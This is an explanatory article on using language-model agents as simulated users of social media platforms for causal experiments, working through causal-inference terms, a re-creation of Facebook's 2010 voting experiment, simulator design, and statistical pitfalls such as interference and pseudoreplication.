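# Simulated users and platforms built on language models as testbeds for causal experiments on social systems

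## What is a simulated social experiment, and what is it meant to show?

A simulated social experiment is an experiment on an artificial society in which language models simulate the people and ordinary software runs the platform where they meet. A researcher changes one thing, such as the order of posts in a feed, and compares the results with those of a run without the change. University groups and companies have built such systems since about 2023. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, names two of the companies, Artificial Societies and Chirper.ai.

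Suppose a social media company wants to know whether a new feed order would make its users less hostile to one another. The present feed puts the posts that draw the most clicks and replies at the top, while the new one would move posts full of partisan contempt further down. Before changing the real feed, the company's researchers write several thousand short descriptions of people, give each one to a language model, and instruct it to act as that person on the platform. They randomly assign half of these simulated users to the present order and the rest to the new one. After the simulated users have read, liked and replied to posts for twenty rounds, the researchers count the hostile replies in each half and find fewer under the new order. Much of the dispute about these experiments concerns whether the same would happen among the company's actual users.

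*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a very similar experiment on real people, 1,256 users of X who agreed to install a browser extension. For seven days, the extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some participants and left the feed unchanged for a control group. Afterwards, the first group rated the opposing party about two points warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

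*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested, on simulated users, feed changes meant to get people to engage with news. Its set-up illustrates the basic terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A persona is a description of the particular person the model is to play, here a name, age, gender and level of education. A simulated user is the model plus its persona, a memory and a set of allowed actions. In this study, users could like, comment, repost or follow, and remembered at most the last five rounds. The simulated platform is the software that draws up the feeds, applies the rules, and keeps the clock and the records. Here it showed each user forty real Twitter posts in each of twenty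 rounds. A run is one complete execution of the simulation under one condition, from the start to the measured outcome.

Li and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that users engaged with news 0.23 times per round when the platform inserted two news posts at random places in the feed, and 1.62 times when it inserted two at or near the top. Both groups got the same number of added posts, so the sevenfold gap comes from where the posts appeared.

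### Why the real experiment is hard

Money and time are the obvious obstacles to experiments on real platforms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Of the 17,095 people who installed their extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. They needed a sample this large because the effects are small. Pooled over the five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. An experiment a tenth of the size would very likely have missed this effect.

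Researchers also have limited access to the platforms. A browser extension can rearrange what a desktop user sees, but Stray and colleagues could not reach the mobile apps, where most people scroll. Only the company can change the ranking itself. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) describe the large platforms as walled gardens, whose companies constantly run experiments, seldom disclose them, and occasionally let in selected academics. Facebook's voting experiment on 61 million people was possible because Facebook took part.

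Even researchers who can run experiments on a real platform face ethical limits. Piccardi and colleagues also ran the reverse treatment, adding hostile posts to some participants' feeds, and those participants reported more anger and sadness while they scrolled. They had consented to take part, but Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms typically run experiments without telling users that they are in one.

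The last two difficulties would remain even with unlimited money and full access. Users affect one another, so giving one person a calmer feed can affect someone whose feed stayed the same. A society also has only one history, so nobody can hold the 2024 election again with different feeds.

A simulator removes most of these obstacles, which explains its appeal. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025), a study of ways to moderate toxic posts, argues that generating evidence costs less than collecting it and gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter can also restart the same society from the same point and change only the feed. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, describe this as creating parallel worlds. When Condom-Tibau and colleagues rated six established kinds of social media experiment,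 simulation scored high on control and scale but low on ecological validity, meaning how closely the setting resembles the real one.

### The causal vocabulary

Simulated social experiments take their terms from the statistics of ordinary experiments, and a small invented example illustrates most of them. Treatment is the condition in which the factor under study changes (here, the new feed order), and control is the condition in which it does not. Suppose the platform has six users and we could know how many hostile replies each would post in a week under either order.

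| User | Present order, Y(0) | New order, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | −3 |
| Ben | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Carl | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Dee | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finn | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The two counts in a person's row are that person's potential outcomes. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome with everyone in treatment minus the mean outcome with everyone in control, or (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]. Here it is 4 − 5 = −1, or one fewer hostile reply per person per week.

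A real experimenter can never complete this table. Ana spends the week under one order or the other, so the number for the other order stays unknown. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025), a survey of open problems in the field, uses Paul Holland's name for this, "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

So the experimenter has to compare different people, and the result depends on who is in which group. If the company makes the new order optional, perhaps Dee, Eva and Finn, who dislike quarrels anyway, switch it on. They average 2 hostile replies and the others average 8, so the new order seems to remove 6 per person. If Ana, Ben and Carl switch it on instead, they average 6 and the others average 2, so the new order seems to add 4. The true effect is −1 in both cases. This problem is called confounding, which means that the groups differ in something other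 than the treatment that affects the outcome.

Errors of this size occur in real data. In his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Peng Ding reanalyses records from a job training programme. In the raw comparison, training appears to have lowered yearly earnings by about 8,500 dollars. After he adjusts for the recorded differences between trainees and the rest, the estimate is a gain of about 1,070 dollars. This kind of adjustment cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

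Randomisation deals with the unrecorded ones too, because it assigns the treatment by chance. There are twenty ways to put three of the six users into treatment. If Ana, Carl and Eva get the treatment, both groups average 4.33 and the estimated effect is zero. In the opposite draw, Ben, Dee and Finn get it, the treatment group averages 3.67 and the control group 5.67, so the estimate is −2. The mean of these two estimates is −1, the true effect. The same holds for every pair of opposite draws, because together the two draws use each number in the table exactly once. The estimate is therefore right on average over all twenty draws. Any single draw can be well off, as both of these were, but the error is typically smaller with more users.

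Everything above assumes that Ana's treatment doesn't affect Ben. When one person's treatment affects another person's outcome, statisticians call it interference, or spillover. The standard example, used in *Causal Inference* (2025), is vaccination, because my risk of infection depends on whether my neighbours are vaccinated as well as on whether I am. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) distinguishes direct interference from contagion, an indirect form in which the treatment changes what one person does, which in turn changes what others do. Social platforms are built to let users influence each other in this indirect way.

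Suppose two of Ben's weekly hostile replies are retorts to Ana, and that Ana stops provoking him once she has the new feed. Giving everyone the new feed now lowers the average by 1.33, since Ben drops to 4. But if an experiment puts Ana in treatment and Ben in control, his lower count is attributed to the old feed. Averaged over all twenty draws, the estimate is −0.93 rather than −1.33. Repeating the experiment does not remove this error, because it no longer comes from chance in the assignment. Ben now has, in principle, a potential outcome for each of the 64 patterns of treatment across the six users, instead of just two.

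An experiment has internal validity if the difference between its conditions is due only to the treatment. Randomisation secures this at the start, but later steps can undo it. Li and colleagues created 15,000 simulated users, assigned them at random to five conditions, and afterwards dropped every user that had taken no action in any round. That left 2,447 in control and between 2,827 and 2,878 in each of the four treatments. If the groups started out equal in size, chance would not produce a gap that large, so the treatments must have influenced who stayed in the sample. The groups in the final comparison are therefore not quite the ones that were randomly assigned. The resulting bias is probably slight, and it probably makes the treatments look weaker than they were, because the dropped users had engaged with no news and removing more of them from control makes that group look more active.

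External validity is whether an effect found in one setting holds in the setting of interest. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of thalidomide, which doctors prescribed as a sleep aid and then gave to pregnant women, causing birth defects. In the table above, the whole effect comes from Ana, Ben and Carl. Even though the first experiment was done correctly, the same feed change would lower the average by 0.2 instead of 1 on a platform where only one user in ten resembles them.

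### From Schelling's grid to language models

Artificial societies are much older than language models. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling described a grid on which agents of two groups live, one to a square, with some squares empty. Each agent moves if the share of its neighbours who belong to its own group is below a set threshold. Even when the threshold is modest, the grid tends to end up sharply segregated, although no agent's rule requires this.

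Schelling's grid is an agent-based model, in which the researcher writes rules for individuals and a computer simulates how the group behaves as a result. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, list the parts of such a model as agents, an environment, and interactions among the agents and with the environment. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, report that the method grew quickly in the 1990s and early 2000s, once ordinary researchers had computers, and gained its own journal and scholarly association, but stalled from about 2010.

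The main complaint was that modellers often chose rules because they seemed sensible, without data on how people behave. With enough adjustable settings, a model can fit almost anything, and a model that reproduces a pattern shows only that its rules are one possible way to produce it. Schelling's grid, for example, produces segregation through individual preferences, but historians of American cities would point to red-lining, the refusal of mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, which the grid leaves out. Researchers who tried to replicate published models almost never could, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Meanwhile, the internet was producing records of what millions of people did, and journals began to ask that models match them. Many social scientists studied the records instead of building models.

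The revival began in 2023, when researchers started letting language models make the agents' decisions, first in a small simulated town. Instead of writing a rule such as "move if fewer than a third of your neighbours are like you", the researcher describes a persona and a situation, and the model generates what the agent says or does next. A simulation of many such agents interacting is called a generative agent-based model. These agents can argue, remember and take offence in ordinary language, which addresses the old criticism that simulated agents were too simple to stand for people. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that language models give agents a great deal of background knowledge about the world, which the older agents lacked.

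Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the change helps with the complaint about evidence, and think it may make the problem worse. A modeller could read the old rules, but nobody can tell from a language model's billions of parameters why a simulated user posted an insult. The model also picks its words partly at random, so two runs with identical settings can differ. This weakens the promise of parallel worlds, because the difference between one treated run and one untreated run mixes the effect of the feed with random variation between runs.

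Xue and colleagues observe that researchers in agent-based modelling have tended to simulate a society and study what emerges rather than experiment on it. In *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024) use the term "generative experiments" for the alternative, in which the researcher intervenes in the artificial society to produce data about causes.

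### Three things an experimenter may want to learn about

Larooij and Törnberg adopt a standard from the older simulation literature, that a model is valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. The purpose therefore has to be settled before the model can be validated. Simulated social experiments are described in similar terms, but their purposes differ. Researchers can use them to study the simulator itself, human beings, or a statistical method.

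Some researchers want to know how a population of language-model agents behaves. They estimate a simulator-conditional effect, which is a treatment effect inside a given simulator, with no claim yet about people. This requires internal validity and enough separate runs. For example, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that when simulated users see a feed ranked by one another's votes, their final posts become more alike in wording. It checks the result on four topics, with four random seeds and two model sizes. Its evidence comes from paired runs. Posts within a run do not count as independent observations, however many there are, because the users have read one another's posts. The paper limits its claims to its own agents and adds that "human-platform claims require human evidence."

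The company in the opening example wants to know the target effect, which is the effect in the real population. More runs cannot supply that, because they only give a more precise estimate of what happens in the simulator. The company needs measurements on people who received the same treatment or a similar one, to compare with the simulated results. Li and colleagues made a comparison of this kind between their added-news conditions and an earlier experiment on human users. A company may also use the simulator only to decide which of twenty feed designs to try on people. For that, the ranking of the designs must carry over to the real population, even if the sizes of the effects do not. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend a similar use, treating such simulations as sources of hypotheses and as pre-tests that do not replace field experiments.

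Statisticians also use simulators to test methods for estimating effects under interference. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023), for example, presents a method for cases where the experimenter does not know who influences whom. Testing such a method means comparing its estimate with the true effect, which is unknown on a real platform because nobody sees the same society both with and without the change. In a simulator, the researcher can run the same society once with everyone in treatment and once with everyone in control, repeat this several times, and take the difference as the true effect. The researcher then runs an ordinary experiment in that society, with half the users in treatment, and applies the method to only those data. In the six-user example above, simply comparing group averages failed this kind of test, giving −0.93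 when the true effect was −1.33. For this purpose, the way simulated users influence one another has to resemble what happens on real platforms, because the method is meant to account for that influence, but it matters little whether they hold the opinions of any actual public.

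## How is an experiment on a simulated platform built and run?

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook showed a message about voting to almost all adult American users who logged in (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million users received a social message at the top of their News Feed. It encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding a polling place, a button marked "I Voted", a counter of users who had clicked the button, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. A second group of 611,044 received an informational message, which was the same except that it left out the pictures of friends. A control group of 613,096 saw no message. The researchers then looked up 6.3 million of these users in public voting records.

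In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) re-created this experiment with simulated users in a simulator they call LLM-SocioPol. It makes a good worked example because they published its prompts and real figures exist for comparison.

### Building the population

Shirani and Bayati began with 20,000 personas from US Census data, which give age, sex, race, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. They assigned each persona at random to an account in a real Twitter follower network, and the persona took over that account's follows. Because the two datasets are unrelated, a very sociable persona can land on an account with hardly any connections. To repair such mismatches, they gave each persona to GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, along with the users it followed and a sample of those it did not. The model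 could then follow or unfollow users for the persona, and it also chose two to four interests and one to seven close friends for it.

Next, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from a different company, gave every simulated user a political stance. The label covers both ideology and voting habits, as in "Slight center-left, rarely votes", and stays fixed throughout so that randomness in the model's output doesn't change a user's politics.

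Finally, Shirani and Bayati assigned a language model to each simulated user. Users with more education and more demanding occupations got GPT-4.1, and the others got a smaller version, Mini or Nano. They reasoned that people differ in political sophistication and that larger models reason in more depth. They do not test whether a small model resembles a person with less schooling. If graduates in this simulator respond differently from other users to a message, the cause may be the persona or the model.

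### One session on the platform

The simulation advances in rounds, each representing one day. When a user is due to log in, the software sends the model a single long prompt. In one printed example, the prompt opens with the persona of a 28-year-old man with a bachelor's degree who works very long hours in a craft and repair job. It then summarizes his last session, six rounds earlier, with two posts he liked and his voting likelihood at the time, 2 out of 4. The software includes a summary like this in every prompt because no information carries over between calls to the model.

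A feed of up to five posts comes next. The software collects posts that the user has not seen or that have new replies. From these it samples some that match the user's interests, some by people the user follows, some popular ones, and the rest at random. It puts posts from followed authors first, then posts that followed users have liked or answered, then posts with the most engagement overall. Each post shows its author's education and occupation and the number of likes from people the user follows.

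Below the feed, the prompt gives the number of days until the election and includes a question about how likely the user is to vote, from 0 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely). The model returns a structured record with a like, a reply or nothing for each post, any follows or unfollows, the new voting likelihood, and the number of rounds until the next login. The software adds some random variation to that number of rounds. The man in the example likes two posts, keeps his voting likelihood at 2, and plans to return in three rounds. A fixed fraction of active users also write a new post, which can then appear in other people's feeds. On election day, every user gets a short final prompt and answers 1 for having voted or 0 for not.

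### The treatments and the runs

Each run starts with 15 warm-up rounds without treatment, so that activity can settle. Treated users then see a banner directly above the voting question every time they log in. The informational banner reads "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social banner adds the number of users who are likely to vote (14,625 in the printed example) and the ID numbers of up to six users the treated user follows who plan to vote. It ends with "Will you?"

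Shirani and Bayati ran five scenarios. One showed no banner to anyone, one showed every user the informational banner, and one showed every user the social banner. The other two, one for each banner, imitated an ordinary experiment by showing it to 20% of users for ten rounds, then 40%, then 80%. They ran the whole set five times, each time with a new random seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random draws. Each of the 25 runs took about 30 hours on 128 processor cores, and together they needed more than three million calls to the models.

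### Simulated and real results

In the simulation, turnout was 5.6 percentage points higher when everyone saw the social banner than when no one saw a banner, and 1.2 points higher when everyone saw the informational one. On Facebook, the social message raised turnout by 0.39 points (standard error 0.17) and the informational message by 0.00 points (standard error 0.28). The simulated effects were in the right order but far too large.

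A second real benchmark comes from the 2012 presidential election, when Facebook repeated the experiment with a banner and with stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Social influence and political mobilization* that the two together raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

| | Shirani and Bayati, simulated | Bond and colleagues, 2010 | Jones and colleagues, 2012 |
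|---|---|---|---|
| Social message: treated minus untreated users | +3.9 points | +0.39 | +0.24 |
| Social message: everyone treated minus no one | +5.6 points | unknown | unknown |
| Extra votes through contacts for each direct extra vote | 0.4 | 4.7 | 2 |

The last row shows a more serious failure than the inflated effect sizes. In 2010 the message drew about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, but only through close friends, who probably also met face to face. In the simulator, most of the effect was direct. Jones and colleagues' figure shows that the real ratio of indirect to direct effects is uncertain, but it was above one in both elections.

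Shirani and Bayati suggest that the simulated effects are large because their users saw the banner for 30 days instead of one, and because nothing else in the simulation competed for attention. Bond and colleagues point out that real users may also have voted by post already or logged in too late. Long exposure probably explains only part of the gap, because the social banner had already raised stated voting intentions by about 1.5 points in the early rounds, before the effect grew to roughly 4. Running the simulation with the banner shown on a single day would help show how much exposure matters. Shirani and Bayati also note that other campaigns have raised turnout by 1 to 10%, which would make 5.6 unremarkable, but a Facebook banner is a much weaker push than a canvasser at the door. They attribute the weak network effect to the lack of offline contact, which fits the Facebook finding about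 close friends.

The simulator also shows what an ordinary experiment would have missed. In the runs where only some users were treated, comparing treated with untreated users gave an estimated effect of 3.9 points, but treating everyone raised turnout by 5.6 points. Shirani and Bayati attribute the missing 1.7 points to spillover, though part of the gap may come from the gradual rollout. By election day, the treated users had seen the banner for 17.5 rounds on average, compared with 30 in the run where everyone was treated. The effect grows with time, so shorter exposure would lower the estimate even without spillover.

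### What the prompts build in

Some of these findings are partly due to how Shirani and Bayati wrote the prompts. Most importantly, they put the treatment and the outcome question next to each other in one prompt. A model that reads an appeal to vote, ending in "Will you?", and must then rate its likelihood of voting has an obvious cue to give a higher rating. In the Facebook experiment, the banner appeared in the News Feed and the outcome came from public records. Bond and colleagues also recorded clicks on an "I Voted" button inside the message. Users who saw their friends' pictures clicked it 2.08 percentage points more often than users who got the informational message, but their turnout was only 0.39 points higher. If people's declarations overstate the effect about fivefold, a simulated effect measured mainly through declarations will probably be too large as well.

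The simulated vote depends on those declarations because the election-day prompt includes the user's last voting likelihood and an instruction to answer in light of it. Shirani and Bayati conclude from the similar results for intentions and votes that stated intentions are "a reliable proxy" for voting, but their prompt comes close to requiring the two to agree.

Their finding that the effect builds up gradually has a similar weakness. Every prompt repeats the user's previous answer, once in the memory summary and again beneath the question, so a small change in one session carries over to the next. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, removed this kind of memory from a simulation of political echo chambers. The users' opinions became more than twice as volatile, and the final polarisation score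 fell from 2.99 to 2.70. This suggests that reminding simulated users of their past answers keeps their opinions more stable.

The peer effects are only partly built into the simulator. A rule at the end of each prompt makes users more likely to engage with posts that people they follow have written or engaged with. The simulator is therefore not evidence that likes spread between contacts, because the researchers asked for that. The rule doesn't mention voting, so it doesn't require contacts to make each other vote, but both the rule and the feed ranking help posts about voting spread. The social banner adds a feedback loop. Once the treatment raises some users' intentions, the counter goes up and more names qualify for other users' banners.

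The ranking of the two messages is the result closest to Facebook's, but the two experiments compare different things. Facebook's informational message included the counter of voters and left out only the friends, while the simulated one leaves out both. A simulated user who sees the social banner learns that roughly three quarters of the population intend to vote, as well as which contacts do, and no scenario tests the two separately. The social banner also contains the whole text of the informational one, so a model that responds to appeals at all would probably respond more to the longer one.

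At least one choice works in the opposite direction. The prompt tells the model to base its answer on the user's fixed political stance, so a user who "rarely votes" should be hard to persuade. The effects are still too large, so the cues in favour of voting must outweigh this instruction. The prompts do not determine how large each effect is or how much of it passes through the network, and both came out wrong. Shirani and Bayati could test the main suspicion by showing the banner in one call and asking about voting in a later call that omits it.

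### Four parts that every simulator needs

Sarangi and colleagues divide a simulator into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, a scheme they call EASE. They want researchers to be able to replace one part without changing the others, which is difficult when a single program mixes the code for the feed, the prompts and the measurements.

The environment is the simulated platform itself, including what each user can see and do. In LLM-SocioPol it consists of the follower network, the pool of posts and the ranking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, offer a more general version that can imitate either X or Reddit. OASIS keeps users, posts, comments and follows in a database, allows 21 kinds of action, from reposting to muting to doing nothing, and records everything each user does. Its Reddit feed ranks posts by a score that Reddit has published:

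h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45000

Here u and d are the numbers of likes and dislikes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a new post ranks equally with one that is 12.5 hours older and has ten times as many net likes. The treatment in an experiment can be a change to the 45,000 alone. For example, doubling it keeps popular posts at the top for longer.

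The experimenter can also treat posts instead of users. Yang and colleagues started some Reddit comments with one like, some with one dislike and others with neither, copying an earlier experiment on people. Simulated users responded to the initial like much as people had. After an initial dislike, they tended to add more dislikes, whereas people had pushed the score back up.

Before language models were used to simulate users, Facebook ran simulations on its real platform. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues (2020), in *WES*, describe a system called WW in which bots ran on the company's own hundreds of millions of lines of code, isolated from real users. Some bots learned by trial and error to act as scammers, and others followed fixed rules as their potential victims. A layer between the bots and the platform let engineers test and compare new restrictions without changing the platform. Ahlgren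 and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which WW had because it ran the real code, from end user realism, which it did not always need. Most newer simulators instead put fluent simulated users on a simplified copy of the platform.

The agents are the simulated users, and a researcher has to choose their model, instructions, persona, memory and way of reasoning. Choices that look trivial can greatly change the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had pairs of simulated players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When GPT-5.2 received the same persona in a descriptive format instead of a plain one, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. For a DeepSeek model, changing the persona's format shifted cooperation by at most 7.7 percentage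 points.

In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) varied seven design choices over 595 runs of a simulated social network and found that the choice of model mattered most. With one model in its standard form, nearly all users began with the same opinion on each question despite their different personas, and few changed their minds. An experiment can hardly detect the effect of a persuasive message on users who already agree. Training the model on real social media posts made opinion changes almost four times as frequent.

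The engine controls time and turn-taking. OASIS gives each user a probability of being active in each hour of the day, based on real posting histories where these exist. *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lets the researcher choose between calling the model separately for each user in a conversation and using one call to write everybody's lines. The single call takes less computation, but it then determines how both sides of an argument behave.

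Sarangi and colleagues show that engine settings unrelated to the treatment can shrink or hide its effect. They compared a chronological feed with one from a recommendation algorithm and found no difference in activity. Users were allowed at most 12 actions per round, and they came close to that limit in all conditions. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, users took 16.91 actions under the algorithm and 15.60 under the chronological feed. Because more than 15 actions on a feed of ten posts is unrealistic, the researchers then added prompts asking for more human behaviour. The strongest version reduced activity to about two actions, and the difference between the feeds shrank or vanished as the prompts grew stronger.

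Sarangi and colleagues' finding that settings changed the treatment effect is more worrying for an experimenter than Ye and colleagues' result. A rewording that lowers cooperation equally in treatment and control leaves the treatment effect intact.

Measurements taken during evaluation can disturb the simulation. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues surveyed their users every 250 steps and, in some runs, let them see their own answers. Almost all the messages those users posted were about the survey questions. For one model, seeing the answers also prevented most of the loss of agreement that otherwise occurred, but for another it made no difference. LLM-SocioPol asks its users about voting in every session and reminds them of their answers, so its control group does not show how users would behave without being surveyed.

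GenSim lets the researcher correct the simulated users as well as measure them. GPT-4o or a human rates or rewrites the users' actions, and the platform retrains the underlying model on those ratings or rewrites. Tang and colleagues report that behaviour became more reasonable, but GPT-4o both supplied the corrections and graded the outcome. If the treated and control societies are retrained separately during an experiment, their users will be simulated by different models, and the comparison will no longer isolate the treatment.

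### Seeds and records

Researchers pair runs to reduce random variation in the measured difference between treatment and control. They start a treatment run and a control run from the same seed, take the difference in outcome, and repeat this with new seeds. If turnout has a standard deviation of σ across runs in each condition, and paired runs have a correlation of ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). When σ is one percentage point, this is 1.41 points for uncorrelated runs and 0.63 points for pairs with a correlation of 0.8. Without pairing, the same precision would take five times as many runs.

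Pairing runs by seed matches only what the seed controls. In LLM-SocioPol, the seed controls which model plays which user, the random part of login times, and the assignment of treatment. It does not control the model's wording, so posts can differ between two paired runs. Once one post differs, other users react to different things, and the correlation between the runs weakens as they go on. The seed also does not change the personas or the Twitter network, so agreement across the five repetitions does not show that a different population would behave the same way.

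The number of repetitions varies widely. Ye and colleagues used 30 paired seeds per condition and treated the run, not the user, as the unit of analysis. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used three repetitions in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*. They built a simulator of a TikTok-like service on top of OASIS and tested whether a language model could plan video makers' posts better than a fixed template. Average revenue from viewers' gifts was 5,690 with the language model and 5,491 with the template, but this difference is smaller than either figure's standard deviation, so the planner may have made no difference.

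For others to check such a result, researchers have to save a record of the run as well as its outcome. For every run, Sarangi and colleagues' software stores the complete settings, the seeds, the starting scenario, a log of events, each user's actions and all survey answers. It also links the run to the hypothesis it was meant to test and to the parts held fixed, so that readers can see which comparisons the researchers planned and which they added after looking at the data. Zhang and colleagues keep a log that the software can add to but not change, so that they can replay a run event by event. The record should also include the prompts, since only the prompts show that LLM-SocioPol's banner sits directly above the question it is supposed to influence.

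Ye and colleagues propose an audit card on which researchers report which design choices they varied and whether the conclusion still held. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) gives the memory window, the amount a simulated user remembers, as an example of what such audits should cover, because researchers often treat it as an implementation detail. In Ye and colleagues' tests, changing the window altered how strongly users clustered by opinion for three of four model families.

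### Scale and cost

OASIS can run a million simulated users, but slowly. One time step, which represents three minutes, took 18 hours on 27 Nvidia A100 GPUs. At that rate, simulating a day would take about a year. With 100,000 users, a step took three hours on five GPUs, and with 10,000 it took twelve minutes on two. In GenSim, one round with 100,000 users took between 50 minutes and a little over four hours, depending on the scenario.

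Larger populations can reveal effects that smaller ones do not. Yang and colleagues showed simulated users false posts that began with a like or a dislike. With 100 users, the initial like or dislike made no difference to how much users disagreed in their comments, but with 10,000 users a dislike clearly did. Tang and colleagues also argue for scale, because results fluctuate less with more users, but their evidence is a simulation of film ratings in which each rating is independent of the others. On a platform where users react to each other, one early post can push an entire run in one direction, and adding users to that run does not average out the effect. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used their computing time for more runs rather than more users. They used small models and at most 4,096 users, which kept each run to between 2 and 11 hours on one processor and made 595 runs feasible.

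The other way to save money is to call the language model less often. Zhang and colleagues' simulator sends a request to the live model if the budget allows, uses a stored earlier answer if one fits, and otherwise follows a simple rule. With these measures, the model that plans the simulated video makers' posts cost only $2.28 on average. But reusing stored answers across seeds removes one source of the variation that the seeds are meant to measure. Saving money this way also limits what an experiment can find. By default, templates produce the viewers' comments, so this simulator cannot show whether a new feed makes people ruder to one another.

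## What does an effect found inside a simulator establish?

In Shirani and Bayati's simulator, turnout was 5.6 percentage points higher when every user saw the social banner than when nobody saw a banner. Strictly, this is a simulator-conditional effect, specific to one combination of prompts, personas, follower network and OpenAI models. As Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), its relevance to a real platform depends on how well the simulator reproduces real users' responses.

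The effect inside the simulator is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes of a run with and without the treatment and E is the average over all the runs the simulator could produce. A researcher sees only a few of those runs, so even a claim limited to the simulator needs an estimate and a margin of error.

The comparison also requires the simulator to be the same in both conditions, which can fail for mundane reasons. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared agents that talked to one another with agents that did not. They requested one of their models, from DeepSeek, under a different name in each condition and did not record the exact versions. Any difference between those two conditions may therefore be partly due to a difference between two models.

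### Counting runs instead of users

Suppose the company that wants to test a new feed order runs its simulation once under each order, with 5,000 simulated users each time. The number of hostile replies per user has a standard deviation of 3, and the average is 0.3 lower under the new order. If all 10,000 counts were independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical chance error) would be 3 × √(2/5000) = 0.06. The difference would be five standard errors from zero, which looks conclusive.

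But the counts are not independent, because one early quarrel can raise everybody's count in a run. If this shared variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.3, the true standard error is √(2 × (0.3² + 3²/5000)), or about 0.43, and a difference of 0.3 could easily arise by chance. Using a million users per run would lower the standard error only to 0.42, but using twenty runs per condition would bring it below 0.10.

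Statisticians call the mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in a single run, which leaves the researcher with "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The guide recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average, and computing all statistics from those numbers.

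The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of variation that comes from differences between runs. With m users per run, treating users as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In the example, ρ is about 0.01 and the factor is about 50, so 5,000 users carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones.

Zheng and colleagues measured this correlation in small groups. Each run had eight copies of the same model, which differed only in a private brief about how to divide a budget. In one condition the agents talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in another they did not talk. The estimates of ρ ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At the upper end, counting all eight agents as independent overstates the sample size by a factor of 1.91, so they are equivalent to about four independent agents. At the lower end, it does not overstate the sample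 size. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five to eight runs. But if a correlation of 0.13 held in a run of 5,000 users, those users would be equivalent to about eight independent ones.

The main experiment in the same study is weaker evidence for the claim in its title. The agents filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the conversations. In one scenario their answers moved by a total of 1.68 points across five traits after talking, compared with 0.76 without conversation. But agents that wrote the same amount of text in private moved by 1.45 points, and chance could explain the remaining gap. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from producing a lot of text. Drift also doesn't establish dependence, because eight agents could all change a great deal without changing together. The correlation between agents in the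 same run is the better reason to count runs rather than agents.

With few runs, some tests cannot produce a statistically significant result, whatever the data. A permutation test compares the observed difference between two groups of runs with the differences from every other way of dividing them. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.10. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs. It compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on Voat, a real forum similar to Reddit, and treats the spread between runs as a result in its own right.

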